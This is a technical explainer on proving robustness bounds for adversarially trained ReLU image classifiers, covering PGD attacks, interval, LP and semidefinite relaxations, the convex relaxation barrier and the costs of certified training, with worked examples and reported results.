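# Certified robustness bounds for adversarially trained networks from semidefinite programming

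## What a certified bound says and when it is vacuous

A certified robustness bound is a proven upper limit on the share of test inputs, usually images, that an attacker can make a neural network misclassify by altering each one slightly. The limit holds for every attack within the agreed size of alteration, known or unknown. Semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation in which the unknown is a matrix, is one way to compute this limit. The method matters most for networks whose makers hardened them against attack but did nothing to make a proof easy.

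Interest in guarantees grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a network misclassifies them even though they look unchanged to a person. Many proposed defences withstood the attacks known at the time but failed against later ones. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, mention seven defences from a single 2018 conference that one group's attacks defeated, and an earlier defence that lasted five days. A proof would end this cycle of new defences and new attacks, at least for the kind of alteration it covers.

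### Networks, perturbation balls and attacks

The networks in question alternate two operations. A linear map multiplies the current vector of numbers by a matrix of weights, and then a ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative entry with zero. With $x^0$ for the input image and $x^1,\dots,x^L$ for the hidden layers, and leaving out constant offsets,

$$x^i = \max(0,\; W^{i-1}x^{i-1}), \qquad i=1,\dots,L.$$

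A last linear map turns $x^L$ into one score $f_j$ for each class $j$, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. One network that Raghunathan and colleagues studied takes the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit from MNIST, passes them through hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, and outputs ten scores. If we knew which of those 350 neurons would output zero, the network would reduce to a single linear map, and a formula would give the most harmful alteration. But there are up to $2^{350}$ on-off patterns, and a small change to the image can switch the network from one pattern to another.

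The perturbation ball is the set of inputs the attacker may choose. In the $\ell_\infty$ ball, each pixel may change by at most $\epsilon$, so the set is a box around the original image. In the $\ell_2$ ball, the total Euclidean distance may be at most $\rho$, and the attacker may concentrate the change in one pixel or spread it over many. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, $\epsilon = 0.1$ allows every pixel to change by a tenth of the full range. The corners of that box are at Euclidean distance $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ from the original image, so radii in the two norms are not directly comparable.

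The standard way to look for a harmful point in the ball is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts somewhere in the ball and computes how the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is) depends on each pixel. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball one step is

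$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ is the true class and $\Pi_B$ is the pulling back.

Adversarial training uses this attack to teach the network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed it as a problem with two levels: choose weights that minimise the average loss, where the loss on each training image is the largest that any allowed perturbation $\delta$ can cause,

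$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the network trains on the images PGD returns. The results were strong for their time, with more than 89% accuracy on MNIST against the strongest attacks the team tried, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but granted that isolated, far worse points might exist. This is decent evidence about gradient search, but it doesn't prove that PGD finds the worst case, because the experiment would not detect a bad point that gradients don't lead to.

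### The verification problem

A verifier tackles the worst case directly. Take a test image $\bar x$ with true class $y$ and perturbation ball $B(\bar x)$. For each rival class $k$, define

$$m_k(\bar x) = \min_{x \in B(\bar x)} \big(f_y(x) - f_k(x)\big).$$

The difference in brackets is the margin, or the true class's lead over the rival. If $m_k(\bar x)$ is positive for every rival, no allowed perturbation can change the answer, so the network is robust at that image. A task with ten classes needs nine such minimisations per image. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, states the problem in this form. Raghunathan and colleagues flip the sign and maximise the rival's lead, so in their notation the network is robust if the maximum is negative for every rival.

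Computing the minimum margin over the ball exactly is intractable in general, so attacks and verifiers are used to bound it from above and below. Any point that an attack finds in the ball has a margin at least as large as the minimum. If that margin is negative, the attack has succeeded, but if it is positive, the minimum may still be lower. A verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum. If that bound is positive for every rival class, the image is certified.

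Each test image is therefore broken, proved robust or undecided. These counts give two bounds on the robust error, the share of test images that some allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify. The share that an attack breaks is a lower bound, since a better attack might break more. This share includes images that the network misclassifies without any change, because the zero perturbation is allowed. The share for which the verifier has no proof, called the certified error, is an upper bound, since some of the undecided images may be robust.

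Suppose an attack fools a network on 12 of 100 images and a verifier proves the network robust on 70 others. The robust error is then between 12% and 30%, with 18 images undecided. A weaker verifier that proves robustness on only 2 images would widen the range for the same network to 12% to 98%. The 98% upper bound is correct, but it is vacuous because it would also be correct for a network that any beginner could break. Raghunathan and colleagues call certified errors above 90% vacuous. Guessing blindly among ten digits gives an error of about 90%.

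For the adversarially trained 350-neuron network above, the same paper reports that at $\epsilon = 0.1$ the PGD attack produced an error of 9%, and the semidefinite bound capped the error at 18%. The gap could come from a weak attack or a loose bound. Under the attack, the average margin was 4.5 on images with a certificate and only 1.2 on those without. Many of the images without a certificate had margins close to zero, so a stronger attack might well break some of them, though the data do not show how many.

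Recent papers mostly report accuracy instead of error, so a certified error of 30% appears as a certified accuracy of 70%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of the validation set for which a verifier proves robustness, and notes that accuracy under attack can never be lower. An attack that broke a certified image would mean the verifier had a bug.

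### Relaxations, soundness and completeness

Most verifiers that avoid an exhaustive search rely on a convex relaxation. The combinations of activations that a network can produce form a non-convex set, on which a minimiser can get stuck in a local minimum. The relaxation replaces this set with a larger convex one, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. On a convex set, any local minimum of a linear function is also a global minimum. The larger set still contains every real behaviour of the network, so its minimum is at or below the true one, and a positive result proves that the image is robust. But it also contains combinations that no input produces, which can make the relaxed minimum too low. If the true minimum margin is 0.5 and the relaxed minimum is −0.3, the image is robust but the verifier cannot certify it.

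A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The LP relaxation fits a ReLU network into this form by enclosing the graph of each ReLU separately in a triangle. Linear programs take comparatively little compute to solve, but the resulting bounds can be useless. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, applied the LP relaxation to an adversarially trained convolutional network, a type that slides small filters across the image. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ on MNIST, PGD failed to break 95.2% of the test images, and the linear program proved 0.4% of them robust. Together, the two methods establish only that the robust error is between 4.8% and 99.6%.

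A semidefinite program also has a linear objective and linear constraints, but its unknown is a symmetric matrix that must be positive semidefinite, that is, have no negative eigenvalues. In the SDP relaxation, the matrix entries represent products of activations, so the constraints can restrict how neurons vary together. Solving this relaxation takes more computation than solving the linear program.

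*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Relaxations are sound and usually incomplete. A PGD search that reported "robust" whenever it found no adversarial example would be complete but unsound, because it would approve every robust image along with some that are not robust. Even a program that never certifies anything is sound, so the certified error matters as much as the soundness guarantee.

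*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field's annual competition scores these failures. Each instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit; a typical property concerns one image and one $\epsilon$. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns none if it runs out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce an input that violates the property.

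### Networks that took no account of the verifier

Certified training tightens a loose bound by changing the network instead of the verifier. It trains the network to minimise the verifier's upper bound on the worst-case loss. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), an earlier paper by the same Stanford researchers, did this with a different semidefinite bound, limited to networks with one hidden layer. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the optimiser may drift towards weights for which the attack finds only a low loss although the worst-case loss is high. Minimising an upper bound steers the optimiser away from weights for which that bound is loose. The network trained this way in the 2018 paper was both robust and certifiable. On an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, the same certificate gave an upper bound far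 above what PGD could achieve.

Dathathri and colleagues call a network verification-agnostic if it was trained without regard to the verification algorithm. Raghunathan and colleagues had called such a network foreign. The label depends on the verifier, so a network trained to minimise a linear-programming bound is still foreign to a semidefinite verifier. A network that has only been adversarially trained is verification-agnostic, however well it resists attack.

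Certified training makes networks easier to verify, but there are still reasons to verify networks trained without it. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) observes that certified training typically gives up some accuracy on unaltered inputs to gain certified accuracy. Networks trained without regard to verification avoid that particular loss. Many networks also already exist, and owners of production systems often cannot easily change their training pipelines. Dathathri and colleagues add that some properties, such as stability under a change of lighting, are hard to write down as formulas, so researchers describe them with a second network that generates the altered images. The verifier must then analyse this generator too, and the generator is verification-agnostic even if the classifier is not.

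Randomised smoothing, a popular rival approach, does not fill the gap because it certifies a different classifier, one that averages the network's answers over many noisy copies of the input. The certificate holds with high probability, not with certainty, and it does not cover the original network run once on one image.

### What a norm-ball certificate leaves out

Each certificate applies to a single input. Raghunathan and colleagues computed theirs on 1,000 random test images, so the 18% upper bound is proven for those images but is only a statistical estimate for new ones, with a sampling error of about ±2.4 percentage points. A certificate at $\epsilon = 0.1$ also holds for every smaller $\epsilon$, but does not cover larger ones.

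In deployment, the true class is unknown. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate then only bounds the distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. The network's answer may still be wrong. An image that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate, so a certificate on an incoming image does not show that the image is clean. Their extreme example is a classifier that gives every input the same answer, which is certifiably stable everywhere but nearly useless. This objection does not hold on a labelled test set, because a wrong answer there counts as an error whether or not it is stable.

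The ball also covers only some of what attackers do. Cullen and colleagues note that certificates of this type are unlikely to cover rotations and translations. Shifting a white digit sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, a change of nearly 1 when the ball allows only 0.1. Raghunathan and colleagues concede that many successful attacks use clearly visible but inconspicuous alterations, which have no good mathematical description. Their relaxation can handle any set of inputs described by linear and quadratic constraints, so the lack of a description for these attacks is more of an obstacle than the solver.

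Finally, the proof assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round. In double-precision arithmetic that rounds downwards, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ comes to 0 if evaluated from left to right and to 1 if the subtraction is done first. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that behave correctly in exact arithmetic but not on particular hardware or software, and these networks fooled every verifier they tested. In a network that was not designed to exploit rounding, the discrepancy should matter mainly where the margin is close to zero. Under the 2026 competition's rule for such cases, a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ on the network's outputs incurs no penalty, but it does not count as evidence against another tool's proof.

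## Why bounds fail on networks not trained to minimise them

How often a relaxation fails on robust images depends on the network's weights as much as on the relaxation. A network with two inputs and two hidden units, which Raghunathan and colleagues use to compare relaxations, is small enough to work through by hand:

$$z_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad z_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2).$$

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the task is to find the largest possible value of $z_1 + z_2$. This sum represents a rival class's lead over the correct class, so a bound that is too high can prevent a proof of robustness. The true maximum is 2. When both units are on, $x_2$ cancels and the sum is $2x_1$, which is at most 2. When only one is on, the sum is $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$, again at most 2.

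### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest bound carries a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ for every neuron through the network, one layer at a time. The largest value of a weighted sum comes from taking the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. With $[W]_+$ for the positive entries of the weight matrix and $[W]_-$ for the negative ones,

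$$u^i = \max\big(0,\; [W]_+ u^{i-1} + [W]_- l^{i-1}\big), \qquad l^i = \max\big(0,\; [W]_+ l^{i-1} + [W]_- u^{i-1}\big).$$

Interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as running the network twice. In the example, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ both range from −2 to 2, so each unit outputs between 0 and 2 and the bound on the sum is 4. But $z_1$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$, and $z_2$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = -1$. Interval arithmetic ignores that the two units share an input.

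The interval bound is loose because it sets $x_2$ to 1 for one unit and to −1 for the other, not because of the ReLUs. If $x_1$ ranges from 2 to 4 instead, both units are always on, so the network is linear. Its true maximum is then 8, but the interval bound is 10 for the same reason.

Interval bounds are tight when a single corner of the perturbation ball pushes all the relevant neurons to their limits at once. If the second unit also computed $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, the bound of 4 would be exact. Ordinary training does not favour weights with this property.

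### The LP triangle

The linear-programming relaxation keeps the inputs as variables, so it can use the cancellation of $x_2$. For a neuron with weights $w$, let $s$ and $t$ be the smallest and largest values of $w \cdot x$ over the ball. In the first layer, for an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $\bar x$, these are $w \cdot \bar x \mp \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$. If $s \ge 0$, the neuron outputs $w \cdot x$, and if $t \le 0$, it outputs zero. Both cases are linear, so the relaxation treats them exactly.

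A neuron with $s < 0 < t$ is unstable, meaning that its ReLU could be on or off. Two sides of the triangle around its graph are the constraints $z \ge 0$ and $z \ge w \cdot x$. The upper side is the straight line from $(s, 0)$ to $(t, t)$:

$$z \;\le\; \frac{t}{t-s}\,\big(w \cdot x - s\big).$$

In the example, $s = -2$ and $t = 2$ for both units, so the upper lines are $z_1 \le \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + 2)$ and $z_2 \le \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2 + 2)$. Adding them gives $z_1 + z_2 \le x_1 + 2$, and the LP bound is 3. The linear program reaches this value at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ by setting both units to 1.5, whereas each unit actually outputs 1.

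The LP does not capture the joint behaviour of neurons in the same layer. For a fixed input, each neuron's output can lie anywhere on the vertical slice through its triangle, and the value of $z_1$ does not restrict the value of $z_2$. The slice is tallest where $w \cdot x = 0$, with height $-st/(t-s)$, which is a quarter of the width of the range when the range is symmetric around zero. The LP is therefore tight on a network that has few unstable neurons or whose unstable neurons have narrow ranges.

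The LP bound gets looser as networks get wider. Suppose a network has $d$ inputs between −1 and 1 and $m$ hidden units whose weights are all randomly $+1$ or $-1$, and we again maximise the sum of the units' outputs. At the all-zero input every unit outputs zero, but the LP allows each one an output of $d/2$, so the sum can reach $md/2$. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the true maximum is at most a constant times $m\sqrt d + d\sqrt m$. If $m$ and $d$ grow together, the LP bound therefore exceeds the true maximum by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the width.

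### The gradient-norm bound

The bound in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* uses the network's slope instead of its individual neurons. Let $f$ be the rival's lead over the true class. If no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$, then $f$ can rise by at most $\epsilon$ times the largest $\ell_1$ norm of its gradient anywhere in the ball:

$$f(x) \;\le\; f(\bar x) + \epsilon \max_{\tilde x \in B(\bar x)} \lVert \nabla f(\tilde x) \rVert_1 .$$

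For a network with one hidden layer, first-layer weights $W$ and output weights $v$, the gradient is $W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s$, where $s_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ is on and 0 if it is off. Finding the steepest slope in the ball would require knowing which on-off patterns occur there. The method instead lets every $s_j$ take any value from 0 to 1, whether or not an input in the ball produces that pattern, so its bound on the slope does not depend on where the image is.

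In the two-unit network the gradient is $(s_1 + s_2,\; s_1 - s_2)$, with a norm of at most 2. At the centre of the original box $f$ is 0, so the gradient bound is 2, which is exact and tighter than the LP bound. But the gradient bound adds 2 to the value of $f$ at the centre wherever the box lies. If $x_1$ ranges from −4 to −2, both units are off on the whole box and the output is always 0. Intervals and the LP both give a bound of 0 there, while the gradient bound is still 2.

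Even when the patterns are free to vary, the maximisation is non-convex. It resembles max-cut, the problem of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The 2018 paper replaced the maximisation with a semidefinite relaxation modelled on a well-known one for max-cut, which loosens the bound a little further. In the example, the allowance rises from 2 to $1 + \sqrt 2$, about 2.41.

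| Range of $x_1$ (with $x_2$ from −1 to 1) | True maximum | Intervals | LP | Gradient norm | Gradient norm after the semidefinite step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.41 |
| 2 to 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8.41 |
| −4 to −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.41 |

Because the bound ignores the input's location, the semidefinite program depends only on the weights, and one solution per pair of classes serves every image. Each program took about 10 minutes to solve and each network about 8 hours, after which each certificate took almost no computation. The bound is tight when the largest gradient that any on-off pattern could produce is close to the gradient around typical images. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that an arbitrary network may have a small gradient only near the data, and the bound is loose on such a network.

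So semidefinite programming does not by itself make a bound tight. Here, the method discarded the information about the image before solving the semidefinite program. The same group's later relaxation for several layers also depends on its constraints on the size of the hidden activations. Without them, it left more than 90% of images uncertified.

### Losses compound with depth

Adding a third unit that takes the first two as inputs shows how errors in one layer carry into the next. Let $z_3 = \max(0,\; z_1 + z_2 - 2.5)$. Since $z_1 + z_2$ never exceeds 2, this unit is always off. Intervals put its input between −2.5 and 1.5, and the LP puts it between −2.5 and 0.5. Both upper bounds are positive, so both methods classify the unit as unstable, and the LP applies the triangle relaxation to it.

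The size of this triangle depends on the layer bounds, the limits on each hidden neuron that the verifier computes beforehand. When the linear program computes these limits itself, the relaxed maximum of $z_3$ is 0.5. When they come from interval arithmetic, the triangle's upper line is higher and the same program gives 1.125. The true maximum is 0 in both cases, and the bounds for a fourth layer would be computed from the inflated value.

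Intervals can widen quickly in a wide network. A neuron with 100 inputs, each with an interval of width 1, and weights of magnitude 0.1 gets an interval of width 10 before its ReLU. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, list this recursion among the causes of loose bounds and expect it to hurt most in very deep or recurrent networks. It can already loosen bounds severely with three hidden layers, as in the adversarially trained 350-neuron network of 2018, where the LP with interval layer bounds certified none of the 1,000 test images.

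### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 there were many fast verifiers, such as Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly, each somewhat better than the last. Salman and colleagues asked how far these improvements could go. They showed that all of these methods replace each activation function separately with a convex region around its graph. The methods differ in which lines bound this region and in whether they solve the resulting problem exactly or approximately. For a ReLU whose input lies between $s$ and $t$, the smallest convex region is a triangle. The tightest bounds this family can give therefore come from using triangles and solving the LP exactly, with layer bounds that also come from exactly solved LPs.

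Dual methods do not get around this limit, even when they start from the original non-convex problem rather than its triangle relaxation. A dual method weights each violation of the network's equations by a multiplier, and any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the margin. Salman and colleagues proved that the best such bound equals the optimum of the layer-wise relaxation. The theorem covers ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, and also max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each patch of a layer) if the patches do not overlap.

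To find out whether the limit matters in practice, they computed it. For each image, they solved linear programs (LPs) for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron, then one for each incorrect class. This took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. For comparison, they ran PGD, a fast greedy version of the LP, and an exact mixed-integer programming solver with a one-hour time limit. The table gives errors on MNIST for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, with a range where the exact solver ran out of time on some images.

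| Training | $\epsilon$ | Error on unaltered images | Error under PGD | Exact solver | Best possible LP | Greedy LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified, with an LP bound | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

On the adversarially trained network, the much greater effort cut the certified error by about ten percentage points, to 61.59%. The exact solver proved that the robust error is at most 34.37%, so at least 27 points of the certified error come from slack in the relaxation rather than from a weak attack.

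A second experiment measured the largest radius that each method could certify. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the LP radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest distance at which PGD found an adversarial example. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. This evidence is weaker because it rests on ten images per dataset, and part of the gap may come from PGD missing closer adversarial examples.

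The theorem does not apply to relaxations that consider several neurons of a layer together, as the semidefinite relaxation does, or to methods that split an unstable neuron into its on and off cases. It also does not show that these alternatives are always better. For a layer with a single neuron, the triangle relaxation can be tighter than the semidefinite one.

A verifier can also get past the barrier while still handling one neuron at a time. The triangle is optimal only if the verifier reduces the neuron's inputs to the single number $w \cdot x$. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced a stronger relaxation for single neurons, and its fast algorithm proved more than any method subject to the barrier could. The two-unit network shows how this is possible. Since $x_1$ is at most 1, $z_1$ cannot exceed $1 + x_2$, and by the same reasoning $z_2$ cannot exceed $1 - x_2$.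 Each inequality involves only one neuron, but it keeps $x_2$ as a separate variable instead of combining it into $w \cdot x$. Adding the two inequalities gives the exact answer of 2.

### How certified training tightens its own bound

The network in the last row of the table has the same architecture as the adversarially trained one. Its error under PGD is only slightly lower, but its greedy LP bound is 18.32%, compared with 71.34% for the adversarially trained network. Most of this improvement comes from the bound being tighter.

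Gradient descent can reduce a verifier's bound on the loss by raising the true margins or by moving the weights to a region where the relaxation is nearly tight. For an LP bound, the second option means fewer unstable neurons, which are those that can switch between on and off when the input is perturbed. Raghunathan and colleagues measured this on two networks with 500 hidden units each. For a typical input, 20% of the units were unstable in the network trained with an LP bound, and 75% in the network trained with the gradient bound. The LP therefore uses roughly 100 triangle relaxations for the first network and 375 for the second.

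Training a network to make one bound tight does not make other bounds tight on it. The LP left 97% of images uncertified on the gradient-trained network, and the gradient bound left 93% uncertified on the LP-trained one. PGD attacks succeeded on only 15% and 18% of the images on these two networks, so one relaxation can evidently be tight on a network where another is loose.

Solving a semidefinite program at every step of training with the gradient bound would be too slow. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* instead used the dual form of the program, in which the main computation is finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. Every setting of the dual variables gives a valid bound, so the optimiser can adjust them together with the weights, and training also produces a certificate.

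### Why tighter relaxations can train worse networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five relaxations and found that tighter ones usually do not make better training objectives. They measured tightness on a network with ordinary training, as the area under the curve of certified images against $\epsilon$. Intervals were the loosest, at 0.73, and CROWN, which bounds each unstable ReLU with one line from above and one from below, was the tightest, at 3.36. They then trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with each relaxation and certified it at $\epsilon = 0.3$. Training with intervals gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%, and training with CROWN gave 70.2%. On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$, intervals reached 29.0%, the best of the tighter relaxations reached 24.3%, and CROWN ran out of memory.

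The problem is the optimisation. Jovanović and colleagues proved that with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation would always do at least as well as a looser one. One of the five relaxations, hBox, is strictly tighter than intervals but gave a lower certified accuracy, 83.7% on the same MNIST network, so gradient descent must have found worse weights for it.

They blame two properties of the training loss. First, some relaxations make the loss discontinuous in the weights. CROWN, for example, chooses between two lower lines for each unstable ReLU, depending on whether more of its input range lies above or below zero. Suppose a network has an input $x$ between −1 and 1, a hidden unit $\max(0, x + w)$ and an output that adds 1 to the hidden unit. CROWN's lower bound on the output is 1 when $w$ is slightly below zero, but nearly 0 when $w$ is slightly above. The gradient on either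 side does not reflect this jump.

The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the first-layer weights. The interval bound is piecewise linear in a shift of those weights. The triangle bound is more complicated because the slope $t/(t-s)$ of the triangle's upper line is a ratio, and these ratios multiply from layer to layer. For two hidden layers of 100 units, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues allows the bound to be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. That is a worst case, but such functions can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

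The explanation fits the results, and the pattern held across different initialisations, learning rates and optimisers. It is less certain how much each property contributes. Modifying a relaxation to improve one property often made another worse, and none of the modified relaxations beat intervals. The paradox also has exceptions. A fully connected network for FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, did slightly better with a mix of CROWN and interval bounds than with intervals alone (41.1% against 40.4%). Training schemes that start with tighter bounds and gradually switch to intervals also often outperform intervals alone.

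### What certified training costs

Certified training reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and the loss grows with the radius. In the 2019 experiments of Salman and colleagues, the small MNIST network had an error of 2.05% on unaltered digits after ordinary training. After LP-based training, the error was 4.09% at $\epsilon = 0.1$, 15.72% at 0.2, 39.22% at 0.3 and 67.97% at 0.4. Interval training has since made the loss at large radii much smaller. Its 86.8% certified accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.3$ implies an error of at most 13.2% on unaltered digits, although on a different architecture.

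Current methods reduce this drawback by mixing certified with adversarial training. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the interval loss and the loss under attack. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around a point that PGD has found. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* replaces the attack term with a penalty for departing from the predictions of an adversarially trained teacher network. None of these losses is a true upper bound, so a separate verifier has to prove robustness after training.

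Kaulen and colleagues write in 2026 that networks from certified training still generally perform "far worse on clean data" than conventional ones. In their CIFAR-10 experiments at $\epsilon = 8/255$, the automatic search for good settings accepted any network with at least 40% accuracy on unaltered images and 25% certified accuracy. These are minimums for the search, not results, but they show how low an accuracy is still considered interesting in this field. At the same radius, *VanillaBench* (2026) lists adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that reach 82–94% on unaltered images and 27–64% under a strong set of attacks. Its undefended reference model reaches 99.44% on unaltered images. The two studies use different architectures, so the difference between their figures does not cleanly measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof.

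Poor tuning caused some of the reported loss of accuracy. With a systematic search, Kaulen and colleagues raised one older method's accuracy on unaltered images by nearly six percentage points at $\epsilon = 2/255$. But researchers in this area commonly choose their settings on the test set, which biases results upward. When the team chose them on separate validation images instead, every trade-off curve got worse.

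Verifying the trained networks also takes a lot of computation. At $\epsilon = 2/255$, checking the selected MTL-IBP networks took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds gave the same trade-off curve in 208 hours. At the larger radius of 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues found only marginal gains since interval training was introduced, and plain interval training still gave some of the best trade-offs.

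## How the semidefinite relaxation works

The relaxation that Raghunathan and colleagues proposed in 2018 tightens the bound by tracking products of activations, without changing the network's weights. For a network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $m$ units, $z = \max(0, Wx)$, the verifier needs an upper bound over the perturbation ball on $c^\top z$, a rival class's score minus the true class's score.

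### From ReLUs to a matrix

Three conditions describe a ReLU with input $x$ and output $z$ exactly:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge x, \qquad z(z - x) = 0.$$

The equation allows only $z = 0$ or $z = x$, and the inequalities require the larger of the two. When the input is 3, $z$ cannot be 0 because it must be at least 3, and when the input is −3, $z$ cannot be −3 because it cannot be negative. The conditions are linear or quadratic and need no separate cases for "on" and "off".

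The limits on each input can also take a quadratic form. The number $x_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$ exactly when $(x_j - l_j)(x_j - u_j) \le 0$, and multiplying out gives

$$x_j^2 \;\le\; (l_j + u_j)\,x_j - l_j u_j .$$

For ordinary numbers, this constraint adds nothing to $l_j \le x_j \le u_j$. It matters later because it limits the square of $x_j$ as well as $x_j$ itself.

The verification problem is now a quadratically constrained quadratic program. With $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, it reads

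$$\max_{x,z}\; c^\top z \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \ge 0,\;\; z \ge Wx,\;\; z \odot z = z \odot (Wx),\;\; x \odot x \le (l+u)\odot x - l \odot u .$$

This is still the original problem, and just as hard. To relax it, stack the constant 1, the inputs and the hidden activations into one vector $v = (1, x, z)$ and form the matrix $P = vv^\top$. Its first row contains the activations themselves, and the other rows contain every product of two of them. Write $P[z]$ for the part of the matrix that holds $z$, $P[xz^\top]$ for the part that holds the products of inputs with hidden activations, and so on. Every constraint is then linear in the entries of $P$:

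$$\begin{aligned}
\max_P\;\; & c^\top P[z] \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & P[1] = 1,\quad P[z] \ge 0,\quad P[z] - W P[x] \ge 0, \\
& (l+u)\odot P[x] - \mathrm{diag}(P[xx^\top]) \ge l\odot u, \\
& \mathrm{diag}(W P[xz^\top]) = \mathrm{diag}(P[zz^\top]),\quad P \succeq 0 .
\end{aligned}$$

The last condition, $P \succeq 0$, means that $P$ is positive semidefinite. Any matrix of the form $vv^\top$ is positive semidefinite and has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. The rank condition is the difficult one because the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two, so these matrices do not form a convex set. The relaxation drops the rank condition and keeps the semidefinite one. Every real run of the network still corresponds to an allowed matrix, so the relaxed maximum cannot be lower than the true one.

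The matrix $P$ is large even for a small network. For the MNIST network with 784 pixels and 350 hidden neurons, $P$ has 1,135 rows and about 645,000 distinct entries, whereas the LP relaxation has one variable for each pixel and each neuron.

### Scalars become vectors

Every positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products between vectors. Raghunathan and colleagues use this fact to picture the relaxation. They represent the constant 1 by a unit vector $\vec e$ and give each input and hidden activation its own vector. The projection of a neuron's vector onto $\vec e$ represents the neuron's value, the vector's squared length represents the square of that value, and the dot product of two neurons' vectors represents the product of their values.

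If all the vectors lie along the line through $\vec e$, the matrix has rank one and describes a real run of the network. Any slack in the relaxation comes from vectors off that line, because their lengths exceed the absolute values of the numbers they represent.

The input constraint becomes $\lVert \vec x\rVert^2 \le (l+u)\,\vec x\cdot\vec e - lu$. It confines $\vec x$ to a ball with its centre at $\tfrac12(l+u)\,\vec e$ and radius $\tfrac12(u-l)$. The ReLU equation becomes $\vec z \cdot (\vec z - \vec x) = 0$, so $\vec z$ is perpendicular to $\vec z - \vec x$. By the theorem about the angle in a semicircle, $\vec z$ lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to $\vec x$. That sphere has its centre at $\vec x/2$ and radius $\lVert\vec x\rVert/2$, so its highest point in the direction of $\vec e$ gives

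$$\vec z\cdot\vec e \;\le\; \tfrac12\big(\vec x\cdot\vec e + \lVert\vec x\rVert\big).$$

A true ReLU satisfies $\max(0,x) = \tfrac12(x + |x|)$. The relaxation replaces the absolute value with the length of a vector. For an input with value 1, the bound is exactly 1 if the vector points along $\vec e$. If the vector is at 60° to $\vec e$, its length is 2 and the bound rises to 1.5.

The squared form of the input limits matters because it bounds the vector's length. If the relaxation kept only $l \le \vec x \cdot \vec e \le u$, the vector could be arbitrarily long at any given value of $\vec x \cdot \vec e$, and the output would have no upper limit.

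### One ReLU alone

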